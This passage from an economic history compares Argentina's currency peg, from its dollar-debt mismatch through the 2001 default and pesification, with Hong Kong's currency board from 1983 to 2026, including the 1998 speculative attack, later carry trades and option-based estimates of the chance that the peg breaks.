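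The government had the same problem, because it collected taxes in pesos and had borrowed almost entirely in foreign currencies. *Sudden Stops, the Real Exchange Rate, and Fiscal Sustainability* (Calvo, Izquierdo and Talvi, 2003) estimates that in 1998 about 93% of Argentina's public debt was in effect payable in foreign currency, while only about 10% of its output, measured by exports, earned any. Of the five Latin American countries the paper compares, Argentina and Ecuador had the worst mismatch and Chile the mildest.

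Borrowing in foreign currency, as Obstfeld recommended, removed one temptation to devalue, because a weaker peso would have increased the government's debt burden. But it also meant that if devaluation became necessary for reasons other than lenders' fears, it would bankrupt the government.

A devaluation would leave shopkeepers, companies and the state unable to honour their dollar contracts, and the government would have to break or rewrite them. Each new dollar loan therefore made leaving the peg slightly more costly and slightly less likely, which made the next dollar loan look safer. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thought that leaving had to be costly for the peg to be credible at the start, and that it became more costly as people arranged their finances around the peg.

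### The bank run of 1995

Mexico's devaluation in December 1994 frightened investors across Latin America, and by May 1995 people had withdrawn about 18% of the deposits in Argentine banks. The central bank could lend to the banks only as far as the backing rule allowed. It lowered banks' reserve requirements, and because the rule let some government bonds count as backing, it could also make loans to troubled banks that a strict currency board could not have made.

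The budget probably did more to stop the run. Just before a presidential election, the government raised value-added tax from 18% to 21%, cut public-sector pay and tightened its finances by about 2% of GDP, and the IMF lent more. Like the steep interest rates that Drazen studied, the tax rise showed traders how much pain the government would accept. Output fell by 2.8% in 1995, but Menem won the election, and the economy grew by 5.5% in 1996 and 8.1% in 1997.

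The IMF's staff were reluctant to support the peg in 1991 and took no formal position on whether Argentina should keep it until March 1995, when they came out in favour. In October 1998 the IMF's managing director, sharing a platform with Menem, called Argentina's recent record "exemplary".

To prepare for another bank run, Argentina also required banks to hold plenty of liquid assets. Its central bank arranged a credit line with a group of international banks, which agreed to pay cash for Argentine government bonds that the central bank would later buy back. This gave the central bank some of the means to rescue a bank without creating unbacked pesos.

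### Recession without a way to devalue

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and lenders lent less to poorer countries worldwide. Calvo and colleagues call this a sudden stop, a large and unexpected fall in the flow of foreign capital. Capital flows to the seven largest Latin American economies fell from 5.6% of their GDP in the second quarter of 1998 to 1.6% three years later, although Russia produced less than 1% of world output and had hardly any financial or trading ties with the region.

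Several other shocks followed within two years. Brazil, Argentina's largest trading partner, abandoned its own peg in January 1999, and the price of a dollar there rose by about 70%. Prices for Argentina's commodity exports fell. The peso rose with the dollar against the euro, although the United States accounted for only about 15% of Argentina's trade. American interest rates rose by 1.75 percentage points between mid-1999 and mid-2000.

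| Year | Change in output | Inflation over the year | Government balance, % of GDP | Public debt, % of GDP | Foreign reserves at year end, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | +8.1% | 0.3% | −2.1 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| 1998 | +3.8% | 0.7% | −2.1 | 40.9 | 24.8 |
| 1999 | −3.4% | −1.8% | −4.2 | 47.6 | 26.3 |
| 2000 | −0.8% | −0.7% | −3.6 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| 2001 | −4.4% | −1.5% | −6.2 | 62.2 | 14.6 |
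| 2002 | −10.9% | 41.0% | −12.8 | not available | 10.5 |

Argentina had to rely on internal devaluation, but consumer prices fell by only about 4% in the three years to the end of 2001. Argentine prices fell by about 14% relative to American prices but rose by about 8% relative to those of all its trading partners, whose currencies had mostly fallen against the dollar.

Falling prices also hurt anyone in debt. A shopkeeper whose takings drop by a tenth still owes the same $600 a month. Lowering the country's prices would therefore bankrupt debtors, either all at once or gradually, depending on how fast prices fell. The central bank could not soften this by cutting interest rates or lending freely to banks, because new pesos had to be backed by dollars. The government could have spent more, but only if foreigners kept lending to it.

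Politicians hardly considered giving up the peg. After Brazil's devaluation, Menem's government proposed adopting the dollar outright, and the announcement alone reassured investors. In the October 1999 election, even the main opposition promised to keep the peg, and its candidate, Fernando de la Rúa, won. His Radical party had lost power ten years earlier because of hyperinflation, which made him especially unlikely to experiment with the currency.

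IMF staff began to study ways out of the peg in August 1999. They concluded that leaving would be "extremely difficult, if not chaotic", with a high risk of hyperinflation, failing banks and a government default, and every later study reached the same conclusion. The staff did not raise the matter with the government or with the IMF's Executive Board, which approves its loans. One reason was the fear that a leak would set off a self-fulfilling attack.

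### The measures of 2001

In October 2000 the vice-president resigned, and that autumn the government in effect could no longer borrow from willing lenders. In January 2001 the IMF raised its commitment to $13.7 billion. The government advertised a package of almost $40 billion, which it called the *blindaje*, or shield. But the World Bank had already committed its $2.4 billion share, and private lenders had agreed only to lend at whatever the market rate turned out to be. The programme assumed that the economy would grow by 2.5% in 2001.

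Interest rates on Argentine bonds fell for a few weeks. By late February the budget was clearly off course, and on 2 March the economy minister, José Luis Machinea, resigned. His successor, Ricardo López Murphy, proposed cuts worth about 1% of GDP, mostly to spending, and the political reaction forced him out on 19 March. De la Rúa then appointed Cavallo, the author of the 1991 law.

Cavallo promised to keep the peg, but announced that the peso would switch from the dollar to a basket of half dollars and half euros on the day a euro cost exactly one dollar. Waiting for that day would have avoided any jump in the peso's value, and the basket suited Argentina's trade better. But until his announcement, the public had treated the dollar rate as beyond discussion, and now the minister who had created it was proposing to change it.

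In April the government removed the central bank's governor, Pedro Pou, and around the same time it relaxed banks' liquidity requirements. The looser requirements freed money for lending but weakened the protection against bank runs that Argentina had built up after 1995. In May the IMF paid out another $1.2 billion even though the government had far exceeded its limits on the deficit and borrowing.

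In early June the government exchanged 52 bonds with a face value of about $30 billion for five new ones with longer maturities. The "mega-swap" postponed payments the government could not afford, but at an interest rate almost ten percentage points above that on US government bonds. If the US rate is 5%, the government would pay about 15%, and a debt growing at that rate doubles in five years. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thought the exchange had "every characteristic" of a gamble for redemption.

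Later in June Cavallo introduced a separate exchange rate for trade, which he called the convergence factor. The treasury paid exporters a subsidy, and charged importers a duty, equal to the difference between the official rate and the rate under the future basket. The euro was then worth about 85 US cents, which made the basket worth 92.5 cents, so an exporter of anything except energy received about 1.08 pesos for each dollar earned. Investors read the measure as an admission that parity no longer suited the country.

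By early July domestic banks and funds had refused to lend the government any more. Cavallo announced a zero-deficit policy, and Congress made it law the same month. Whenever the government expected a deficit, it had to cut all spending except interest by the same proportion, including wages and pensions. The government meant to prove its discipline, but it also revealed that it had run out of lenders. Depositors withdrew money faster, and by late July Argentine bonds yielded 16 percentage points more than American ones.

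The government asked the IMF for a large sum at once. On 21 August the managing director said he would recommend another $8 billion, and the Executive Board approved it on 7 September, with two directors abstaining. Argentina received $5 billion immediately, and the IMF set aside the other $3 billion for a debt reduction that nobody had yet designed. The increase brought the IMF's total commitments to $22 billion.

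About a week before the recommendation, the IMF's managing director asked selected senior staff for their views. The optimists put the chance of success at 20–30%, and a clear majority opposed the loan, arguing that the money would leave the country and Argentina would owe the IMF more. Staff had also calculated that the government would need an annual surplus before interest of 4.5% of GDP until 2006 to make the debt sustainable. The surplus had never reached 2% in the previous ten years.

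### Default and the end of parity

At the end of November depositors rushed to withdraw their money. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week per account and restricted transfers abroad. IMF staff had predicted in the summer how the crisis would unfold, from default to political breakdown, and had advised against freezing deposits. A few days after the freeze, the IMF announced that it could not complete its review of the programme, and Argentina did not receive the payment due that month.

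Looting and street protests followed, and more than thirty people died. Cavallo resigned on 19 December and De la Rúa the next day. An interim president, Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, announced a default on the government's debt and left office after a week. Under his successor, Eduardo Duhalde, Congress ended parity on 6 January 2002. For a month the government kept an official rate of 1.40 pesos to the dollar alongside a free market rate, and in February it let the peso float. At the end of 2002 a dollar cost 3.4 pesos.

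Output fell by 10.9% in 2002, bringing the total fall since 1998 to about 18%. Unemployment rose above 20%. According to the official household survey, 57.5% of people in the main cities were below the poverty line in October 2002, up from 38.3% a year earlier. Prices rose by 41% during 2002, far less than in the hyperinflation that the peg's defenders had feared.

In February 2002 the government converted dollar bank loans into pesos at one peso to the dollar, and dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos to the dollar. At the exchange rate at the end of that year, and leaving aside later adjustments for inflation, a $100 debt was worth $29 and a $100 deposit was worth $41.

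The conversion helped borrowers and hurt savers, and banks bore the difference between the rate for loans, 1 peso per dollar, and the rate for deposits, 1.4. For example, a bank that had lent $100 million and owed depositors $90 million now had loans of 100 million pesos and deposits of 126 million, so it was insolvent even if every borrower repaid. The government gave the banks bonds to make up the shortfall, which passed the loss on to taxpayers. Calvo and colleagues report rough estimates of $7 billion to $13 billion for the rescue, on top of about $6 billion that public banks had already received to cover withdrawals.

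### Why the peg failed

Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, blamed the collapse mainly on the budget. The government ran a surplus only in 1993, although the economy grew fast for most of the decade, and it missed the deficit target in its IMF programme every year from 1994. Provincial governors had little reason to be careful because the federal government had to raise the money they spent. The annual deficits also understated the borrowing because they left out court-ordered payments of overdue pensions, which added over 2% of GDP a year to the debt between 1993 and 1999. Output grew by 29% from 1992 to 1998, yet public debt rose from 28% to 41% of GDP.

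However, these figures would not have alarmed many people at the time. Brazil's public debt was 51% of GDP in 1998. In February 1999 the IMF's research department advised against tightening the Argentine budget further, because the deficit was low and doing so would probably have a modest effect on confidence.

Calvo and colleagues thought the trouble started with the sudden stop in capital inflows. They estimated that the government's 1998 surplus before interest payments was only 0.3% of GDP below the level needed to keep the debt stable. They then asked what would have happened if foreigners had stopped financing the country's external deficit altogether.

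In 1998 Argentina's exports, after payments such as interest to foreigners, covered about 66% of its spending on imports, and foreign capital covered the other 34%. Calvo and two co-authors used imports as a measure of spending on tradable goods, which are goods that a country can export or import. If the capital stops, people have to buy about a third fewer tradable goods. Because they are poorer, they also spend about a third less on local goods and services, such as haircuts and building work. These have to become much cheaper relative to imports before barbers and builders can find enough customers again. Suppose that a 1% fall in their relative price raises demand by 0.4%, the lowest estimate that Calvo and his co-authors found. Then tradable goods have to become about 86% more expensive relative to local ones, which is equivalent to a 46% fall in the relative price of local goods. A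 floating currency can bring about that change within months, but under the peg wages and local prices would have had to collapse.

A change that large also transforms the public debt, which is mostly in dollars while tax revenue mostly is not.

| Argentina in 1998 | Public debt, % of GDP | Surplus before interest needed to keep the debt stable, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| As it was | 36.5 | 1.2 |
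| After the change in relative prices | 49.7 | 1.6 |
| With interest rates two points higher and growth one point lower | 49.7 | 3.1 |
| With the cost of rescuing banks and firms | 58.6 | 3.6 |

The actual surplus was 0.9%. If the government could not permanently raise it to the level in the last row, its creditors would have to write off about three-quarters of the debt. The table probably understates the problem, because it uses the 46% figure as the rise in the price of tradable goods. With the 86% rise given by the paper's own equation, the debt comes to about 60% of GDP before any rescue. On the other hand, the paper uses the lowest estimate of how demand responds to prices and assumes that producers cannot switch to exports, and both choices enlarge the change required. According to the paper, the figures should be used to rank countries, not as forecasts.

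In the spring of 2000, three investment banks estimated that the peso was overvalued by between 7% and 17%. Their estimates probably differ from Calvo's because they made different assumptions about foreign lending. The peso was somewhat overvalued if lending continued, but far more overvalued if it stopped for good. Investors took a long time to decide which was more likely, and until August 2000 Argentine bonds paid a lower interest rate than the emerging-market average.

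Other countries in the region withstood the same sudden stop. Chile exported more and had less dollar debt, so a 50% real depreciation would have raised its public debt only from 17.3% to 18.7% of GDP, while Argentina's would have risen from 36.5% to 50.8%. Brazil had a larger debt than Argentina, but much of it was in its own currency. Brazil also improved its budget balance by 3.5% of GDP in one year after giving up its peg.

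The comparison is also compatible with Mussa's argument. Because Argentina had few exports and owed debts in dollars, it could afford far less debt than Brazil, and it had most of a decade of growth in which to reduce it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office took a similar position, tracing the country's vulnerability to the combination of weak budgets and a peg that left the budget as the only tool for dealing with a bad year.

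Hanke and Kurt Schuler have stressed how far the system departed from an orthodox currency board, and Hanke later refused to count it as one. The text of the law supports them, and in 2001 the government rewrote rules that an orthodox board is supposed to protect from such changes. However, it is harder to see how an orthodox board would have survived. Reserves averaged about 120% of the central bank's money between 1992 and 2001, so the backing was not obviously too thin. But bank deposits, which no currency board backs, came to more than 60 billion pesos, against reserves of $25 billion at the end of 2000. An orthodox board would have spared investors the talk of pegging to a basket of currencies and adding a second exchange rate. Borrowers would still have owed dollars, the government would still have lost its lenders, and the central bank would have had even less to lend during the run.

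### The price of waiting

Argentina probably had its last chance to leave the peg with little economic damage in 1996 and 1997, according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. Large inflows of foreign money would have supported a floating peso. Interest rates on pesos were at most about two percentage points above those on dollars, and often much closer, so investors did not expect a large fall in the peso even if the peg ended. But the economy was booming, the public liked the peg and Menem owed much of his prestige to it, so he had no reason to give it up.

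The evaluators also found that the IMF had supported Argentina for too long. Almost all the internal memoranda from late 1997 opposed a new programme on the terms under discussion, but management went ahead. The evaluators thought the loan of January 2001 was unlikely to work but defensible for a country with a reasonable record, and criticised the IMF mainly for having no plan in case it failed. They thought there was ample evidence by May that it had failed, and that the money spent on defending the peg during 2001 would have done more good softening the consequences of leaving it. They recommended that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules" at the start of any crisis, with criteria for deciding when to change course. British officials had drawn much the same lesson from the sterling crisis of 1992.

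The government and its lenders kept defending the peg because, at each decision, leaving it meant immediate bankruptcies, a banking collapse and default, whereas one more loan or budget cut might work and do less damage that month. One member of the Executive Board defended the May payment by arguing that nobody had proposed a strategy that promised to be less costly. The prospect of this damage deterred the government and its lenders from leaving, as the peg's designers had intended, but did nothing to reduce the pressure on the economy.

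Meanwhile, leaving the peg became more damaging during 2001. Public debt rose from 51% to 62% of GDP, and the country lost over $10 billion of reserves despite the IMF's loans. Bank lending to the public sector rose from 17.9% of bank assets at the end of 2000 to 27.2% a year later, so a government default would now bring down more of the banking system. The depositors who ran in November had good reason to think the banks could not pay them back.

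Calvo and colleagues doubted that floating the peso in January 2000 would have spared Argentina the crisis. The government would probably not have let the peso fall as far as the economy needed, and interest rates would have soared because people expected it to fall further. Dollar debts would have been just as unpayable, so the government would still have had to restructure its own. But De la Rúa had just won an election, and he could have started repairing the banks and restructuring the debt before the mega-swap and the other financial operations of 2001 made both more expensive.

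## Hong Kong's currency board, 1983–2026

Under the Linked Exchange Rate System, the price of a US dollar has stayed within about ten cents of 7.80 Hong Kong dollars since October 1983. The peg survived the heaviest attack Hong Kong's currency has faced, which was under way when Russia defaulted in August 1998, and the more than five years of falling consumer prices that followed. Russia's default also set off Argentina's long recession, and Argentina's peg broke after consumer prices there had fallen about a quarter as far as Hong Kong's did.

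### How the link began

Hong Kong was a British colony, and Britain's lease on most of the land was due to expire in 1997. When Thatcher went to Beijing in September 1982 to discuss the territory's future, its currency had been floating for almost eight years. A US dollar cost about 6 Hong Kong dollars. The talks went badly, people who feared Chinese rule sold the currency, and on 24 September 1983 a US dollar cost 9.60 Hong Kong dollars. Shoppers bought up the rice, some shops began to price their goods in US dollars, and within days the government had to take over a failing bank.

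John Greenwood, an economist at a fund management company, had argued in a journal he edited for a return to something like the currency board that the colony had run until 1972. On 15 October the government announced that it would do this, at a rate of HK$7.80 to the US dollar. From the following Monday, the commercial banks that issue most of Hong Kong's banknotes had to give the government one US dollar for every HK$7.80 they issued. They could get the US dollar back by returning the notes. The selling soon stopped, although nobody yet knew on what terms China would take over.

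The rule covered only banknotes, not the balances that banks used to settle payments with each other. Officials decided case by case when to buy Hong Kong dollars and how far to let interest rates rise.

### The double bet of August 1998

Speculators attacked the Hong Kong dollar in October 1997, three months after Thailand gave up its peg. Banks then held only a couple of billion Hong Kong dollars in settlement balances. Banks that had sold more than that to the HKMA could not get the cash to pay for the US dollars they had bought, and on 23 October the overnight interest rate touched 280%. The peg held, but the Hang Seng share index, which was full of banks and property companies, fell 1,211 points that day, or about 10%.

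This suggested a way to profit from the interest-rate defence. A hedge fund would borrow Hong Kong dollars for several months at a fixed rate, then sell Hang Seng futures, which paid the seller HK$50 for every point the index fell. Finally, it would sell the borrowed Hong Kong dollars in large amounts. The fund would gain on the currency if the peg broke, and on the futures if the HKMA let interest rates soar, which would push shares down.

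Joseph Yam, the HKMA's chief executive, estimated that by August 1998 hedge funds had borrowed more than HK$30 billion, at a cost of about HK$4 million a day, and had sold about 80,000 futures contracts. On those figures, the funds would gain HK$4 million for each point the index fell, so a fall of one point a day would cover the borrowing cost. The table extends this calculation to higher interest rates.

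| Yearly cost of borrowing Hong Kong dollars, after interest earned on US dollars | Cost per day of borrowing HK$30 billion | Fall in the index that pays for one day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | HK$4 million | 1 point |
| 15% | HK$12 million | 3 points |
| 280% | HK$230 million | 58 points |

Even at the 280% rate of October 1997, the funds would have needed the index to fall 58 points to cover a day's borrowing, and it fell by twenty times as much. Funds that had borrowed in advance would not have paid the higher rate. These speculators stood to earn more when the HKMA defended the currency harder in the usual way.

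In early August 1998 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority bought Hong Kong dollars with its reserves and returned the money to the banking system, which kept interest rates from jumping. Shares kept falling, and on 13 August the Hang Seng Index closed at 6,660, 60% below its peak a year earlier. The next day the authorities started buying shares and index futures. They spent HK$118 billion, about a sixth of Hong Kong's foreign reserves, in ten trading days and stopped on 28 August, when the month's futures contracts expired. The index closed that day at 7,830, so anyone who had sold futures near the bottom lost heavily.

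The purchases damaged Hong Kong's reputation for leaving markets alone, and Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, criticised them. If the defence had failed, the government would have lost money on its shares as well as its currency. Instead, it sold most of the shares to the public at a profit, through a fund that tracked the index. But the purchases may not have ended the attack on their own. Russia defaulted three days after they began, and Long-Term Capital Management, a large American hedge fund, nearly collapsed in September. Funds around the world had to close their positions, including their bets against Hong Kong.

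### New rules in 1998 and 2005

On 5 September 1998 the HKMA announced seven technical changes. One was a promise to buy Hong Kong dollars from any licensed bank on demand at 7.75 to the US dollar, so banks knew at what rate it would intervene. From April 1999 it moved that rate by a hundredth of a cent a day until the rate reached 7.80.

The HKMA also opened a discount window, where banks could borrow Hong Kong dollars overnight against Exchange Fund Bills and Notes, the short-term debt that the HKMA issues. Banks had faced penalties for borrowing repeatedly under the previous arrangement, but they could now borrow against this paper as often as they needed, and they held far more of it than they held in settlement balances. A sale of a few billion Hong Kong dollars could therefore no longer push the overnight rate to 280%. The HKMA undertook to issue new paper only when US dollars came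 in, so that foreign reserves would back the paper too.

These changes made the currency board less automatic, because a bank that could borrow cash was under less pressure when people sold the currency. But speculators could no longer cause the spike in interest rates that their futures contracts depended on.

In 2003 the pressure on the Hong Kong dollar was upward. Traders expected China to let its currency, the renminbi, rise, and bought Hong Kong dollars in the hope that they would rise with it. The HKMA had promised to stop the Hong Kong dollar from falling but had never said how far it could rise, and the price of a US dollar dropped below HK$7.75. In May 2005 the HKMA promised to sell Hong Kong dollars without limit at 7.75 to the US dollar, and over the next five weeks it moved the rate at which it would buy them from 7.80 to 7.85. China revalued the renminbi that July, and the Hong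 Kong dollar stayed inside the new band.

### What the law requires and what the HKMA adds

The Basic Law, the statute under which China has governed Hong Kong since 1997, requires a 100% reserve fund behind the currency and directs the government to avoid budget deficits. It does not mention the US dollar or a rate of 7.80, so the government could choose another anchor without amending it. The law also forbids exchange controls, so the government could not protect a peg by stopping people from moving money abroad. Because capital can move freely, the government must choose between a fixed exchange rate and an independent interest rate.

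The HKMA set the stricter commitments itself. It holds US dollar reserves equal to at least 100% of the whole monetary base and matches every change in the base with an equal change in reserves. By contrast, Argentina's central bank could count Argentine government bonds towards its backing. In the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee's *Report on Currency Board Operations*, Hong Kong's monetary base had four parts on 22 April 2026.

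| Part of the monetary base | HK$ billion |
|---|---|
| Certificates that back the commercial banks' notes | 648.8 |
| Government notes and coin | 13.3 |
| Banks' settlement balances, called the Aggregate Balance | 53.8 |
| Exchange Fund Bills and Notes | 1,345.5 |
| Total | 2,061.4 |
| US dollar assets set aside as backing | 2,298.8 |

Suppose the rate reaches 7.85 and a pension fund sells HK$7.85 billion through its bank. The bank can take those Hong Kong dollars to the HKMA, which has to pay US$1 billion for them. The HKMA deducts HK$7.85 billion from the bank's settlement account, and the Aggregate Balance drops from HK$53.8 billion to about HK$46 billion. As under any currency board, banks bid for the remaining cash, which raises the rate at which they lend to each other, the Hong Kong interbank offered rate (HIBOR). Some traders then buy Hong Kong dollars back, and the currency moves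 away from its limit. At 7.75 the process reverses. The HKMA sells Hong Kong dollars, the banks have more cash than they need, and HIBOR falls.

Banks can ease the squeeze by borrowing at the discount window. They pay the base rate, which the HKMA normally sets by formula at half a percentage point above the bottom of the Federal Reserve's target range, or higher if recent HIBORs have averaged more than that. The HKMA can also let some of its bills mature without replacing them, which converts them into cash without changing the monetary base. Because the HKMA has this kind of discretion, Hanke did not count Hong Kong as a true currency board.

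### Both edges in one summer

The HKMA has bought or sold Hong Kong dollars at the edges of the band many times. Ng and Kim (2026), in *Inside the LERS*, count 19 purchases at 7.85 in April and May 2018 and six sales at 7.75 in late April 2020.

The heaviest recent selling began in 2022, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly and US dollar rates moved well above HIBOR. In a carry trade, traders borrowed Hong Kong dollars and held US dollars to earn the difference between the two rates. The currency fell to 7.85 per US dollar, and the HKMA's purchases of Hong Kong dollars cut the Aggregate Balance from over HK$300 billion in early 2022 to under HK$50 billion by mid-2023. HIBOR rose until the carry trade was no longer profitable. The peg held, although Bill Ackman, an American hedge fund manager, had announced in November 2022 that he had bet on it breaking.

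In spring 2025, mainland Chinese investors bought large amounts of Hong Kong shares. The US dollar was falling, and traders who had borrowed Hong Kong dollars hurried to buy them back. In early May the currency hit 7.75 to the US dollar four times. The HKMA sold Hong Kong dollars as it had promised, and the Aggregate Balance rose from HK$44.6 billion to HK$173.4 billion within a month. Banks had so much cash that the overnight HIBOR fell almost to zero, while the comparable US rate was above 4%.

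These conditions were ideal for a carry trade. A trader who borrowed Hong Kong dollars and bought US dollars at 7.75 would earn about four percentage points a year. As long as the HKMA kept its promise, the exchange rate could not move against him, and he would gain another 1.3% if the currency slid to 7.85. Enough people took the trade to push the rate to 7.85 by late June. Banks sold Hong Kong dollars to the HKMA at that rate twelve times between late June and mid-August, and the Aggregate Balance was back to HK$54.1 billion at the end of August.

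The HKMA created the conditions for the summer's selling by doing what its rules required in May, but those rules also limited the damage. Traders were betting that the currency would move from one side of its band to the other, and they made money without the peg breaking. *How Credible Is Hong Kong's Currency Peg* (Jermann, Wei and Yue, 2026) describes the reversal as quite unlike the slow, one-directional crises in textbooks.

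### Near the weak edge in 2026

The Hong Kong dollar drifted towards 7.85 again in 2026, but more slowly. It traded between 7.7818 and 7.8387 from the end of December to 22 April, and between 7.8289 and 7.8397 over the next two months, according to the HKMA's *Record of discussion of meeting of Exchange Fund Advisory Committee Currency Board* (2026). The HKMA did not have to intervene at either edge of the trading band in those six months, and the Aggregate Balance stayed at about HK$54 billion.

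On 22 April banks could borrow Hong Kong dollars for a month at 1.15 percentage points less than US dollars. Ng and Kim explain that such a gap can last because the HKMA has to trade only when the exchange rate reaches 7.75 or 7.85, whatever the gap between interest rates, and because people buying Hong Kong shares can offset the carry trade in the meantime. The band is another reason. At that day's rate of 7.8319, a carry trader could gain at most another 0.2% from the exchange rate while the peg held, but could lose 1% if the currency went back to 7.75. In May 2025, the exchange rate could move only in the trader's favour while the peg held.

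In daily data from 2015 to 2025, Ng and Kim found that the exchange rate was more closely associated with the gap between short-term US and Hong Kong interest rates than with share purchases or market anxiety. When the gap was one percentage point wider, the Hong Kong dollar tended to be two to five cents weaker, in a trading band ten cents wide. They conclude that the system is working normally. The HKMA's trades at the edges of the band move interest rates, so the data cannot cleanly separate cause from effect, but they show no sign that traders moved the currency because they feared a collapse.

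The Federal Reserve raised its rate in September 2026 for the first time in three years, and the HKMA followed the next day, raising its base rate to 4.25%. HSBC and Standard Chartered kept their lending rates unchanged, according to Reuters' *Hong Kong Monetary Authority raises rate for first time in three years* (2026). By early October the Hong Kong dollar was at about 7.847 to the US dollar. HKMA chief executive Eddie Yue attributed the weakness to the wider interest rate gap and lower demand for Hong Kong shares, according to Leung's *Widening HKD-USD rate gap pushes HKD towards 7.8500 weak-side CU* (2026).

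With the Aggregate Balance this low, even a small purchase by the HKMA could make borrowing costs jump. Strategists quoted in Bloomberg's *Hong Kong's Low Aggregate Balance Sparks Rate Volatility Concern* disagreed about how much this mattered. Morgan Stanley analysts noted that the balance was only 2.6% of the monetary base and that deposits were growing faster than loans. Carie Li of DBS Bank thought the low balance itself deterred carry traders, since a sudden rise in HIBOR could wipe out their profits. Frances Cheung of Oversea-Chinese Banking Corporation expected the HKMA to turn some of its paper into cash if the balance shrank too fast, and warned that this would counteract its currency purchases.

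On 12 November banks borrowed HK$7.7 billion at the discount window, the most since December 2019, according to the Hong Kong news service 經濟通 in *《港元利率》港元拆息普遍向上，貼現窗投放逾76億近七年高位，一個月拆息升至2.68厘，連升三日* (2026). The overnight rate was 2.5% the next day. At the start of December the Hong Kong dollar was still close to 7.85 to the US dollar, according to METROHK's *港元續近弱方，日圓轉強，歐英澳幣齊走弱* (2026).

### Estimating the chance that the peg breaks

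Currency option prices are a better guide to confidence in the peg than the exchange rate, which stays in the band until the day the peg ends. An option to buy US dollars at HK$7.90 in three months' time is worthless if the peg holds, so its buyers are paying for the possibility that the peg breaks.

Suppose an option to buy US dollars at HK$7.90 costs 1.8 Hong Kong cents per US dollar. If buyers expect a US dollar to cost HK$8.50 without the peg, the option would pay 60 cents after a break, so its price implies a 3% chance of one. If they expect a US dollar to cost only HK$8.10, the option would pay 20 cents, and the same price implies a 9% chance. Estimating the chance of a break from option prices therefore requires an estimate of the exchange rate without the peg.

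For each day from 2007 to 2025, Jermann and colleagues estimated the probability that the peg would break and the value the currency would have under a float. They used the exchange rate, interest rates and the prices of four three-month options with different strike prices. In their model, the peg either survives each period or breaks, and if it breaks the currency jumps to its floating value. An option's price is the average of its values in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

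The standard option formula, Black-Scholes, doesn't account for a central bank that buys and sells at fixed prices. It assumes that possible exchange rates follow a bell-shaped curve. For example, if the rate is 7.84 and options suggest a typical move of 4 cents in three months, the curve puts about a 40% chance on a rate above 7.85. But nobody needs to pay more than 7.85 while the HKMA is selling US dollars at that price. The rate has spent most of its time near one edge of its trading band or the other, so the true distribution looks U-shaped. Over the whole period, Black-Scholes gives an average chance of 67% that the rate would go through 7.85 within 90 days, while Jermann and his co-authors put the average chance of a break at 3%. An older method, which Genberg and Hui applied to Hong Kong in 2011, estimates the shape of the distribution from option prices, and its results fall between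 the two.

| Period | Estimated chance that the peg would survive the next three months |
|---|---|
| Average, 2007–2025 | 97% |
| August 2019, when the renminbi fell past seven to the US dollar | About 69% |
| Late 2022, during the Federal Reserve's rate rises | About 50% |

The estimates also show a sharp drop in the summer of 2025, but they probably exaggerate the danger. If the peg had really faced an average 3% chance of breaking in each of the 74 quarters from 2007 to mid-2025, it would have had at best about a one in ten chance of surviving. Hong Kong may have been lucky, but more likely buyers paid more for the options than the risk alone justified, as people do for most kinds of insurance. The estimates are a better measure of when traders worried than of how likely a break was.

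The peg's chance of survival fell when the renminbi weakened, when US interest rates rose above Hong Kong's and when the Aggregate Balance shrank. The link with the Aggregate Balance may be weak evidence that a smaller balance endangers the peg. In 2022 and 2023 the balance shrank because the HKMA was already buying Hong Kong dollars that traders were selling. In 2026 it was just as low, though the HKMA had bought none.

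The estimated value of the Hong Kong dollar without the peg also moved with the renminbi. Traders seem to expect that if Hong Kong ever drops its peg to the US dollar, it will tie its currency to the renminbi in some way rather than let it float.

### Why it has held

The HKMA held US$440.5 billion in foreign currency reserves at the end of October 2026, more than five times the currency in circulation, according to The Standard's *HK foreign currency reserve rises to US$440.5b at end-October*. But the reserves were only about 36% of all the Hong Kong dollars that people held in cash and deposits. Like any currency board, Hong Kong's could pay out its whole monetary base but not cover a flight of all its deposits. Ordinary people's willingness to keep their savings in Hong Kong dollars therefore matters as much to the peg as the ratio of reserves to base money.

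Sound public finances removed one of Obstfeld's reasons for giving up a defensible peg. The government had almost no debt and large savings in 1998, so fear of a devaluation could not push up its borrowing costs, and a devaluation would have brought it no fiscal relief. But the government's fiscal reserves fell from nearly HK$1.2 trillion in 2019 to HK$646 billion at the end of October 2026. The Standard's *HK records $19.1b fiscal deficit in seven months to October* gives a deficit of HK$19 billion, but that figure counts money raised by selling bonds as income. Without the bonds, spending exceeded revenue by HK$119 billion. The full-year gap should be smaller, since most profits and salaries taxes arrive near the end of the financial year.

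Banks were another strength. Home prices fell by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2003, and at the worst point about 106,000 households owed more than their homes were worth. Yet serious arrears never exceeded about 1.4% of mortgages. Banks had seldom lent more than 70% of a home's price, and most borrowers earned the currency they owed, unlike many in Argentina.

Prices and wages in Hong Kong could also fall. Consumer prices dropped by about 16% between 1998 and 2004, and the government cut its own employees' pay. This internal devaluation, which Argentina needed but barely began, restored much of the competitiveness that Hong Kong had lost when its neighbours devalued.

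Hong Kong's political system shielded the peg from people who suffered under it. Its mortgages mostly carry floating rates, as Britain's did in 1992, but its voters do not choose their government, so its leaders did not have to face homeowners at an election as British ministers did. In July 2003, with unemployment above 8%, about half a million people marched against a security bill and a failing administration. The chief executive, Tung Chee-hwa, resigned in 2005 and was succeeded by Donald Tsang, who as financial secretary had ordered the share purchases of 1998. Beijing supported the peg throughout.

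In its report on 2025, the HKMA repeated the International Monetary Fund's explanation that the peg is credible because of its transparent rules and Hong Kong's reserves, bank supervision, flexible economy and careful budgets. This explanation leaves out the damage that abandoning the peg would do. Hong Kong depends on finance and trade, and many people keep money there because they know what it will be worth in US dollars. A government that broke the peg after more than forty years would put that business at risk.

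The reserves could not protect the peg against a political threat. In 2020 American officials discussed limiting Hong Kong banks' access to US dollars to punish China, but then dropped the idea. Greenwood has said that only something as drastic as a geopolitical crisis would put the peg in serious danger.

### What it has cost

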